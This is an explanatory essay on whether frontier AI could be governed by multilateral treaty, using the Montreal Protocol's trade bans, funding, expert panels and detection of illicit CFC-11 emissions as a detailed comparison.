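# Can AI be governed by multilateral treaty? Opacity, diffusion and concentration

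## What a treaty must achieve, and three properties that affect it

A multilateral treaty is a binding agreement among many states. Companies cannot be parties to it, even when they own the factories or software that the treaty limits, so each state has to impose the obligations on its own firms through domestic law. States have restricted several technologies by treaty since the 1960s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most of its parties from acquiring nuclear weapons, the conventions of 1972 and 1993 ban biological and chemical weapons respectively, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 led to the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Countries have almost entirely stopped producing CFCs, but the Soviet Union built a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty that banned it.

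Politics explains some of that unevenness, and so do the technologies themselves. Some activities are easier to monitor than others, some skills spread faster, and some products come from only a few places. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a candidate for governance by treaty. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

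### Joining, complying and responding to breaches

A treaty that limits a technology has to get states to join, get them to comply, and provide for some response when they don't comply. Joining is voluntary and usually takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty, which signals support and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It later ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. Ratification makes the state a party, while a state that has not accepted the obligations is a non-party.

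A state may stay out of even a treaty it approves of because it can free ride, benefiting from other states' restraint without restraining itself. Suppose each of ten states can cut a pollutant at a cost of 3, and every cut gives each of the ten a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each has a net gain of 7. If one state doesn't cut while the other nine do, it gains 9. If all ten reason this way, none of them cuts and they all miss out on the gain of 7.

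The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that, because no one can force a country to join and members can leave, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its own terms must make membership worth more to each member than leaving. One of his two models solves jointly for the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders, and the other treats the agreement as a repeated game among the same states. In both models, when many countries share a resource, such treaties improve little on what states would have done without them. The models concern shared environmental resources, and whether they carry over to AI depends on what states would gain from restraint in AI.

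A treaty's terms can change whether a country gains by joining, though. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties and offered poorer members money. India had planned to expand its CFC production and at first refused to join. It signed in 1992, once its potential export market had shrunk and other countries had promised to help pay for the phase-out, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts.

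Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a successor to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases would have to enforce both participation and compliance, since a treaty can fail because too few states join or because its members ignore it. Enforcing compliance depends on verification, the process by which parties judge whether others are keeping the agreement. They can use inspections, satellites, exchanged data or espionage. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five security arrangements and concluded that inspection powers had been vital to the nuclear and chemical regimes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

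Responding to a breach is often harder still. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect nuclear facilities but cannot punish violators. Its board reports a suspected violator to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions that each member state must carry out. In Iran's case, an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, IAEA inspectors found violations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from that deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran later cut back its compliance.

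The Security Council is the nearest thing to a world authority, but each of its five permanent members can veto its decisions. Two of the five are the United States and China. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) places them far ahead of all other countries in AI development, so they are the states that an AI treaty would most need to hold to its terms. Since either could block Council action against itself, any response to a violation would be left to the other parties to the treaty. For example, after Russia halted inspections and then suspended its participation in New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but as Wasil and colleagues point out, neither could confirm the other's compliance as easily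 as before.

States can write a court or an arbitration panel into an agreement. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, the legal scholars Scott and Stephan treat this as a real choice for drafters and explore whether too much outside coercion weakens voluntary cooperation. But a court or panel has only the powers that the parties grant it, so states must first consent to its authority.

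### The legal position of AI

As of early December 2026, no binding worldwide treaty limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The closest legal instrument is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and one ratification, by the European Union. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so none of the three required member ratifications had been made. China had not signed.

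Even if it entered into force, the convention would not limit frontier AI. Its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects its exemptions for most private-sector activity to weaken its effect. The EU and Norway have declared that they will also apply its principles to private firms. The Hungarian site Portfolio, in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh describes the convention as "expressive hard law", a formally binding instrument that so far works mostly as a signal.

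Everything else is at an earlier stage. Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September 2026 (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). According to the dpa-AFX wire report *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he asked them only to "begin discussions". The summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, the Romanian agency Mediafax noted in *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on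 human control of military SI*, found no mention of this in any written statement after their talks.

Robert Trager (2026) sees little hope for now that the two countries will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. His essay on slowing the AI race appeared in *Foreign Affairs* and was reprinted in Greek as *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*.

### Making a frontier model

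Developers begin with specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A handful of firms design these chips, and fewer still can manufacture them. The developer, or a cloud company that rents to it, installs tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centres and links them to work on a single problem. A large site can draw as much electricity as a city.

Training then uses this processing power, or compute, to produce a model. The model starts as a very long list of random numbers, called weights, which determine how it converts an input into an output. The training program feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real next word, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Engineers measure the total work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which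 are single additions or multiplications. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform a little under 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days. Further rounds of training, with worked examples, ratings and problems that have checkable answers, teach the model to follow instructions and carry out longer tasks.

Training produces a file of weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a laptop's drive, and anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. The developer may keep them on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets it monitor customers and cut them off. It may instead publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. It may also use the model internally for months before outsiders know about it. Running a model also takes compute, but a single answer needs only a tiny fraction of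 what training took.

### Opacity, diffusion and concentration

Opacity is the difficulty an outsider has in seeing what someone is doing, what a product can do, or who caused a harm. A satellite image can reveal a large data centre by its cooling plant and power lines, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so the activity is opaque. The product can be opaque too. A chemist can identify a CFC from a sample and infer its effect on ozone from its composition, but nobody can determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights. Evaluators have to test for them, and tests can miss some. The cause of a harm can also be opaque, since investigators of a cyberattack may be unable to tell which model wrote the code or who was running it.

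Opacity is different from secrecy, which people can choose to end. An open-weight model's weights are public, but its abilities remain hard to establish. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. A disclosure law could change that, but it could not make firms disclose an ability they had not found. How opaque the activity is remains in dispute. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that states can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

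Diffusion is the spread of a technology, whether as know-how, copies or use. Know-how lets a newcomer build the technology, and copies let a newcomer have it without building it. Use, which is all that adoption covers, may involve neither, since a person can type questions into a chat service without holding the model's weights or knowing how to train one. dpa-AFX reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at the Barbados summit that AI diffusion needed to speed up in the global South, and he most likely meant adoption. A treaty negotiator would worry more about copies. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, gives the example of China's open-weight models, which already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America and so lie beyond the reach of any regime that governs only Western developers.

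Concentration is the degree to which few countries, firms or suppliers control production. It can differ by level. Several American companies may compete to build the best model while a single government has authority over all of them, and all of them may depend on the same chip manufacturer. Concentration is also different from market power, the ability to raise prices without losing customers. A few firms can still compete hard on price, and a famous brand can charge a premium for something that fifty rivals know how to make. For a treaty, the useful measure is how many governments must consent and how many sites someone must monitor. If fifty rivals can make the product, restraint by the market leader only moves production elsewhere.

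Concentration and diffusion can also be high at once. Guterres said in Barbados that the capacity to weaponise AI lay with two countries and a limited number of companies. Wilkinson and colleagues describe private corporations increasingly controlling the frontier while less capable AI spreads around the world.

The table gives rough initial grades for CFCs when states negotiated the Montreal Protocol, for enriched uranium, and for a trained frontier model.

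| | CFCs in the 1980s | Enriched uranium | Trained frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Low: known molecules, large plants, measurable in the air | Medium: samples reveal the enrichment level, but a state can hide a centrifuge hall | High for abilities and for the cause of a harm; disputed for training |
| Diffusion | Know-how old and widespread; use almost universal; every tonne needs a factory | Slow: know-how took decades to spread; every kilogram needs enrichment | Copies and use spread very fast; the know-how and means to build one spread more slowly |
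| Concentration | High: a small group of chemical firms, mostly in rich countries | High: fewer than twenty countries have ever enriched it | High for frontier developers and chips; low for older open-weight models |

Uranium and AI receive some similar grades, but a treaty could control them at different points. A state that wants more CFCs or enriched uranium has to produce them in a plant, so inspectors can monitor the supply by monitoring the plant. An AI model needs a data centre for training, but once its weights are public, copying the model takes only storage and a network connection. Any limit on who may possess a given model would therefore have to take effect before release, while the work still depends on chips, electricity and a few identifiable firms.

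## How the Montreal Protocol worked

States adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Two years earlier, in the Vienna Convention, they had promised to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer without committing to any cuts. Chemists had warned since 1974 that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight frees chlorine that destroys ozone, and British researchers had reported in 1985 that the ozone over Antarctica thinned sharply each spring. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused this "ozone hole", so the negotiators agreed on moderate cuts and included a procedure for changing them.

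The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989. Article 16 required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986, so small states could not bring it into force on their own. An AI treaty could set a similar condition using shares of the world's advanced chips, if states could agree on how many each held.

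### What the parties had to count and cut

Annex A of the 1987 text lists five CFCs and three firefighting chemicals called halons. Each has an ozone-depleting potential, meaning the ozone loss that a kilogram of it causes relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. The potential is 1 for CFC-11, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 10 for halon-1301. A party multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by its potential and adds up the results separately for CFCs and halons. One hundred tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 count as 100 + 40 = 140 tonnes. If the party has to halve that total, it can give up CFC-113 entirely and cut CFC-11 by 30 tonnes, or keep all its CFC-113 and cut CFC-11 by 70, whichever costs less.

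The Montreal Protocol's list of controlled chemicals works because governments accept the scores for how much each one depletes ozone. A list of controlled AI models would need a feature that inspectors can check as readily as a chemical's identity and that also indicates how dangerous a model is. Training compute is easier to check than ability, but two models trained with the same compute can differ widely in what they can do.

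The treaty limits both production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 has consumed 70. Governments can work this out from factory records and customs forms, without tracking individual products to their buyers. From 1993, Article 3 stopped countries from subtracting exports to non-parties. If the 50 tonnes went to a non-party, the country's consumption would be 120.

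The protocol's definitions exclude some trade and production. A refrigerator containing CFCs does not count as an import of CFCs when it crosses a border. Since a 1990 amendment, production has also excluded feedstock, the chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals. That exemption looked harmless when the controlled uses were much larger, but some feedstock leaks. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research showing that feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. The parties postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

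The same calculation would work for AI chips, which can be counted as they leave the factory, but not for model weights, because a developer that exports a copy still has the original.

Article 2 required each party to freeze its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. For halons it required only a freeze, from 1992. Production had similar limits, but a party could exceed them by up to 10 per cent of its 1986 output, or 15 per cent from July 1998, to supply developing countries or to let parties concentrate production in fewer plants.

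The Protocol could set limits as percentages of 1986 levels because companies knew roughly how much they had made and sold that year. States would need a comparable inventory of chips or training runs before they could set percentage limits for AI. They would also probably be capping something that is growing fast, which is harder to agree on than reductions from a known level.

### How the parties changed the rules

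One of the two ways the parties can revise the Protocol is by adjustment, which changes the scores or the cuts for chemicals already on the list. Under Article 2, the parties must seek consensus and can vote if that fails. In 1987 a vote needed two-thirds of the parties present, representing at least half of the parties' total consumption. Since 1990 it has needed two-thirds overall, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN notifies them, and no parliament has to ratify it. In practice the parties have decided by consensus.

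Adding a chemical or institution to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties have adopted five, in 1990, 1992, 1997, 1999 and 2016.

The parties used adjustments to tighten the CFC schedule quickly. By 1990, scientists had linked the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, and the parties meeting in London replaced the 50 per cent cut in consumption, due by the late 1990s, with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the phase-out forward to the start of 1996. Amendments meanwhile lengthened the list of controlled substances. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, publishes both the original and current versions. *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* has a single article on control measures. The current text, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, has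 ten more, from Article 2A on CFCs to Article 2J on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later generation of refrigerants.

A compute threshold in an AI treaty would go out of date as developers learned to build more capable models with the same compute, so the treaty would need something like the Protocol's adjustment procedure, and probably a faster one. States would have to accept in advance that a vote could bind them. The Protocol's parties accepted this knowing that they could leave, since Article 19 lets a state withdraw on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years.

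### Trade bans, extra time and money

Article 4 made staying out of the treaty costly by restricting trade with non-parties. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, each party had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 it could not export the chemicals to them either. The parties then listed products that contain the chemicals, including refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols and insulation boards, and agreed to ban imports of those from non-parties too. A non-party could be exempted from the bans if it submitted data showing that it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

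The article also required the parties to consider a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them. Electronics were the obvious example, because manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113 and none of it stayed on the board. In 1993 the parties concluded that such a ban was not feasible. AI would raise this difficulty for all kinds of products, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer designed a part with a prohibited model. A trade ban for AI would have to cover chips or access to data centres, and it would work only if non-parties could not get them elsewhere.

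The protocol gave developing countries more time. Under Article 5, those that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person a year could delay compliance by ten years, provided they stayed below that level. The parties later replaced this delay with separate dates for developing countries, which had to freeze CFC consumption in 1999 at their 1995–1997 average, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010.

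Delaying AI limits for some countries would do little harm while those countries had few large data centres. The delay would need its own ceiling, like the 0.3-kilogram rule for CFCs, or developers could move their training runs to countries where the limits had not yet begun.

The 1987 text offered developing countries only technical assistance, under Article 10. The London amendment of 1990 changed that article to create the Multilateral Fund, which richer parties pay into according to the UN's scale of contributions. The fund covers agreed incremental costs, meaning the extra expense of complying. If a factory would have replaced its foam-making machine anyway, the fund pays only the difference in cost between the old kind and one that works without CFCs. An Executive Committee of seven developing and seven richer countries approves the spending. Three UN agencies, the World Bank and bilateral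 donors carry out the projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*.

Article 5 states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this money and on the transfer of technology. If such a country has done everything practicable and still cannot comply, it may notify the Secretariat. The parties must then decide what to do before anyone can start a non-compliance case against it.

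An accountant can check what it costs to convert a foam factory. Contributors to an AI fund would first have to decide what to compensate, because a country that agreed not to train a powerful model would be giving up gains that nobody knows how to price. Access to other countries' models, or testing laboratories, would be easier to price.

### Expert panels and breaches

Article 6 requires the parties to reassess the controls at least every four years, using expert panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer, a second panel covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises on substitutes and their cost. TEAP's committees cover particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and fire protection, and include engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals. The Earth Negotiations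 Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes a meeting at which TEAP presented its estimate of the next three years' funding needs and delegates discussed fire suppression in aircraft and new propellants for inhalers.

An AI panel could be organized like TEAP. Its members would need to test models before release, which only the developers can allow, and most of the people who know these systems best work for the firms the treaty would regulate. TEAP has the same conflict of interest, but outsiders can check a refrigeration engineer's claim about a substitute by running a refrigerator on it.

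Article 7 requires each party to report its production, imports and exports to the Secretariat every year. The 1987 text did not set out a procedure for handling breaches, and the parties adopted one in 1992. Cases go to the Implementation Committee, which is made up of ten parties. A party can bring a case against another party or report itself, and the Secretariat can raise a case based on the reported figures. The committee seeks an amicable solution and makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the offender's rights under the treaty, including trading rights.

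In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. They backed international funding for Russia, required regular reports and restricted where it could export its CFCs. Russia closed its last CFC production at the end of 2000, nearly five years late. The non-compliance procedure suited a government that admitted its breach and lacked money. An AI treaty could copy the Protocol's implementation committee fairly easily, but it would also need annual figures as informative as CFC tonnages, and few governments now collect any.

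### CFC-11 after 2012

Official figures do not reveal a factory that nobody has reported. The parties faced that problem with CFC-11, which manufacturers had long used to make insulating foam. Every country was supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010, apart from small exemptions. The "bank" of CFC-11 in old foam and equipment would keep leaking for decades, but the leak should have shrunk each year.

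Researchers can calculate total emissions without asking any government. CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and survives there for about 52 years on average, so a few dozen remote stations are enough to estimate how much the air contains. Emissions E then follow from

E = dB/dt + B/τ

where B is the amount in the atmosphere, dB/dt is its change per year and τ is the lifetime. In round numbers, an atmosphere holding 5.5 million tonnes loses about 106,000 tonnes a year to sunlight. If measurements show the total falling by only 50,000 tonnes a year, then someone must be emitting about 56,000. If the fall slows to 37,000 while the loss barely changes, emissions have risen by about 13,000 tonnes.

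In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues published *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes (±5,000), or about a quarter, after 2012, while reported production was close to zero. Changes in the winds that carry air between the stratosphere and the surface could have explained part of the slowdown in the decline of atmospheric CFC-11, so they also compared the hemispheres. The north's excess of CFC-11 over the south had grown, which pointed to a northern source, and pollution measurements in Hawaii suggested eastern Asia.

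Two kinds of evidence then narrowed down the source. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 in foam. Atmospheric scientists used weather models to trace individual pollution plumes detected at two nearby stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. In 2019 they estimated that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces, as they recount in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

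The Chinese government cracked down on production, and concentrations resumed their decline, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. In February 2021 Montzka's team estimated that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000 tonnes, back to the average for 2008–2012.

It is less certain how much of this the exposure itself achieved. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, says in *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline* that emissions began to fall shortly after scientists drew attention to them in 2018. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11*, date the drop in Chinese production to 2017–2018. They inferred this from leaks of other chemicals involved in making CFC-11, which fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did.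 Some producers may therefore have cut back before the first paper appeared. Park and colleagues use the word "perhaps" when crediting the timely reporting and the response of Chinese industry and government. They also estimate that the bank in eastern China was up to 112,000 tonnes larger in 2019 than before 2013. The additional CFC-11 will go on leaking, though they expect no substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery.

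The method also has gaps. Inside Climate News reports that illegal production in eastern China accounted for roughly half of the global rise. The rest may have come from China or from regions with no station nearby, and large parts of the world still have none. In November 2025, the parties adopted a decision on improving regional monitoring (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Less than a year later, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported a WMO warning that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

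Outsiders found a hidden breach, measured it and located much of it without entering a factory. They could do so because the banned substance itself caused the harm and stayed in air that every country shares. A secret training run releases no such substance, so parties to an AI treaty would need something else to monitor from outside, such as chip sales or electricity use. They would also need to detect breaches faster. Six years passed between the first rise in emissions and the paper that reported it, a delay that was tolerable because the ozone layer responds slowly.

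### Results up to 2026

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the level of these substances over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since peaking around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The decline is slow because the chemicals last so long.

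The Scientific Assessment Panel's 2022 report projected that, if policies stayed in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery may take longer than that. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, published in The Pulse of NH in November 2026, puts Antarctic recovery in the 2070s, and Down To Earth gives the same decade for full restoration. The complete 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

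The area of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the Protocol's effect. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. NASA ozone researcher Paul Newman said the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 level (NOAA, 2026).

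The most important change since the 1990s came in October 2016, when the parties agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs under the treaty. Companies had adopted HFCs as replacements because they contain no chlorine and so spare the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Richer countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85 per cent by 2045 or 2047, depending on their group. Full compliance could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Kigali Amendment took effect in 2019, but its ban on trade with non-parties will begin only in 2033.

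By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The other 22, which include Iran, Algeria and Ukraine, remain bound by the rest of the treaty but not by the limits on HFCs, as is usual with an amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties met their first targets. These figures come mainly from governments, though, and atmospheric estimates of HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, do not match reported emissions. IISD, the institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, described such discrepancies as one of the more contentious issues at the parties' 2025 meeting.

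The Multilateral Fund also has less money, with $695 million agreed by the parties for 2027–2029, down from a record $965 million for 2024–2026. Of the $695 million, $335 million was left over from earlier years. TEAP had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the fund for that period, allAfrica reported during the negotiations.

### Targets or learning

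Charles Sabel, a law professor, and David Victor, a political scientist, argue in *Fixing the Climate* (2022) that the binding 1987 targets, with which most summaries of the Protocol's success begin, mattered less than the process of learning and revision that developed around them. The negotiators did not know how far they could cut CFCs, or what would replace them in most uses, so they set provisional goals and handed the practical problems to committees of people who worked with the chemicals. The committees found out which substitutes worked and which uses needed more time, and the parties then tightened the schedule or granted exemptions accordingly. On this view, the diplomats who wrote the Kyoto Protocol copied Montreal's targets and timetables but left out the process that had made them achievable.

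Electronics fits this account well. Manufacturers had regarded CFC-113 as essential for cleaning circuit boards. Engineers from rival companies pooled their results and found that water-based cleaners worked for many boards, and that some boards needed no cleaning if a different soldering material was used. Negotiators could not have written these solutions into a treaty in 1987. The rapid move from a 50 per cent cut to a complete phase-out also suggests that the original number was a starting point. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, later described Montreal as a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to the New Indian Express opinion article *Climate action whose time is here*.

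But the companies in those committees had strong reasons to cooperate, because they knew that the parties would ban the chemicals with or without their help and that a plant in a non-party country would lose its export markets. Sabel and Victor themselves treat the threat of a harsh default rule as a condition of the learning, since without one a firm does better by declaring that a problem can't be solved. So their argument doesn't show that targets are unnecessary, and the treaty had both targets and committees from the start, which makes their effects hard to separate. The CFC-11 case also weakens a strong version of the claim. Foam makers in China already had access to approved substitutes, but some went back to the banned chemical until researchers detected it and the government enforced the ban.

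On this reading of the Montreal Protocol, an AI treaty would do better to start with loose limits and revise them often than to wait until states know the right threshold. It would need a credible penalty for developers that stall and a way to tell whether a proposed fix works. Engineers could confirm within months that a circuit board was clean without CFC-113, but tests of an AI model can miss a dangerous ability.

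## Whether states gain from joining

Opacity, diffusion and concentration affect whether the parties to a treaty can detect cheating, how long a limit can hold and how many governments must consent to it. They do not determine what each government expects to gain or lose by accepting the limit, which economists call its payoffs, so a treaty that is easy to monitor can still attract no members. Two governments could have equally visible data centres and equally few AI firms, and one might sign while the other refused because it believed it was about to gain an advantage.

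What states gain from joining a treaty depends on both the problem and how the treaty is written. The payoffs were already favourable for the ozone treaty, and its negotiators improved them with a trade ban.

### How a trade ban creates a tipping point

Barrett calls the ban on trade with non-parties the Montreal Protocol's main incentive to join and comply. In his account, the parties never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. Other governments believed the threat because the parties had their own reason to carry it out. If only some countries cut CFC production, the industry would drift towards the countries without limits, a problem economists call leakage. Banning imports from those countries would protect the parties' own firms as well as the ozone layer.

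A small game with invented numbers shows how such a ban affects free riding. Ten countries each decide whether to join a treaty restraining some harmful activity. Joining costs a country 5 and gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. With no trade ban, joining leaves a country 5 − 1 = 4 worse off whatever the others do, so all ten free ride and each misses out on the 10 − 5 = 5 it would gain if all joined.

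Now suppose that members refuse to trade with non-members, and that each broken trading relationship costs both countries 1. Let k be the number of the other nine countries that have already joined. A country that joins too receives k + 1 from everyone's restraint, pays 5, and loses 1 for each of the 9 − k countries still outside:

(k + 1) − 5 − (9 − k) = 2k − 13

If k of the other nine countries have joined, a country that stays out gains k from their restraint and loses k in trade with them, for a net payoff of 0. Joining gives it 2k − 13, so it is better off joining only if at least seven of the others have joined.

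| Others that have joined | No ban: join | No ban: stay out | Ban: join | Ban: stay out | Ban, cost of 15: join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 | −23 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | −7 | 0 | −17 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 | −11 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The ban creates a tipping point. If six countries have joined, a seventh would get −1 by joining, so it stays out, and the six members, who each get −3, would do better to leave. If seven have joined, an eighth gets 1 by joining, a ninth 3 and a tenth 5. Universal membership and no membership are both stable, and the difficulty is getting from no members to all ten.

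A rule on entry into force can protect countries that ratify early. If the treaty in the game took effect only once eight countries had ratified it, no country would have to comply before then, and each of the eight would have a net gain of 1 from the first day. The Protocol's ratification threshold gave early ratifiers some of the same protection.

The last column of the table gives the payoffs of a country whose cost is 15, because it expects a decisive lead and counts the loss of that lead as a further 10. Even when all nine others are members, it gets −5 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it never joins. The other nine can carry on without it and get 3 each. The treaty would also survive a second such country, but a third would leave the remaining seven with −1 each and the treaty would collapse. In one respect the game makes a treaty look easier to sustain than it would be for AI, because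 it assumes that every country's restraint is equally valuable to the rest, whereas in AI the countries with the most to give up are also those whose restraint matters most.

A harsher ban could bring the reluctant country in. If each side lost 2 instead of 1 from a broken relationship, the country would get 9 − 18 = −9 by staying out of a treaty with nine members, worse than the −5 it would get by joining. But every member would also lose 2, and Barrett warns that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. His example of a punishment that worked is the steel dispute of 2002, when the United States imposed tariffs that broke World Trade Organization rules. The rules let the European Union retaliate, and it drew up tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, to take effect less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted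 the steel tariffs before the EU had to impose its own.

Retaliation of that kind harms the offender and does little harm to the punisher. The Kyoto Protocol instead relied on the offender to punish itself. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could first bargain for a looser limit for that period, or miss the target again.

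Another reason a trade ban against a leading AI power would fail is that treaty members would lose access to the best models and chips, which might well hurt them more than it hurt that country.

### What the United States expected from ozone action

The real payoffs in 1987 looked much better than those in the game, at least for the largest user of CFCs. The law professor Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports these estimates for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

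| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States cuts CFCs alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Countries cut together under the Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

On these figures, the United States had no incentive to free ride. Its own cuts were worth about 65 times what they cost, even if no other country followed. Other countries' cuts were worth another $2.2 trillion to it at no extra cost, so it also had a strong reason to want a treaty.

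Most of the benefit came from avoided illness. The analysts projected that, without controls, the United States would have more than five million deaths from skin cancer and more than 25 million cases of cataracts by 2165. A 50 per cent cut in CFCs would reduce those totals to 200,000 and two million. The dollar value depends heavily on the discount rate, and the analysts chose a low one, which gives more weight to deaths a century away. The figures are in line with an analysis that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in 1988. Sunstein concedes that the science allowed no uncontroversial number and that the agency may have wanted the agreement to look good. He argues that what mattered was how the government perceived its interests, and nobody at the time produced a systematic analysis that pointed the other way.

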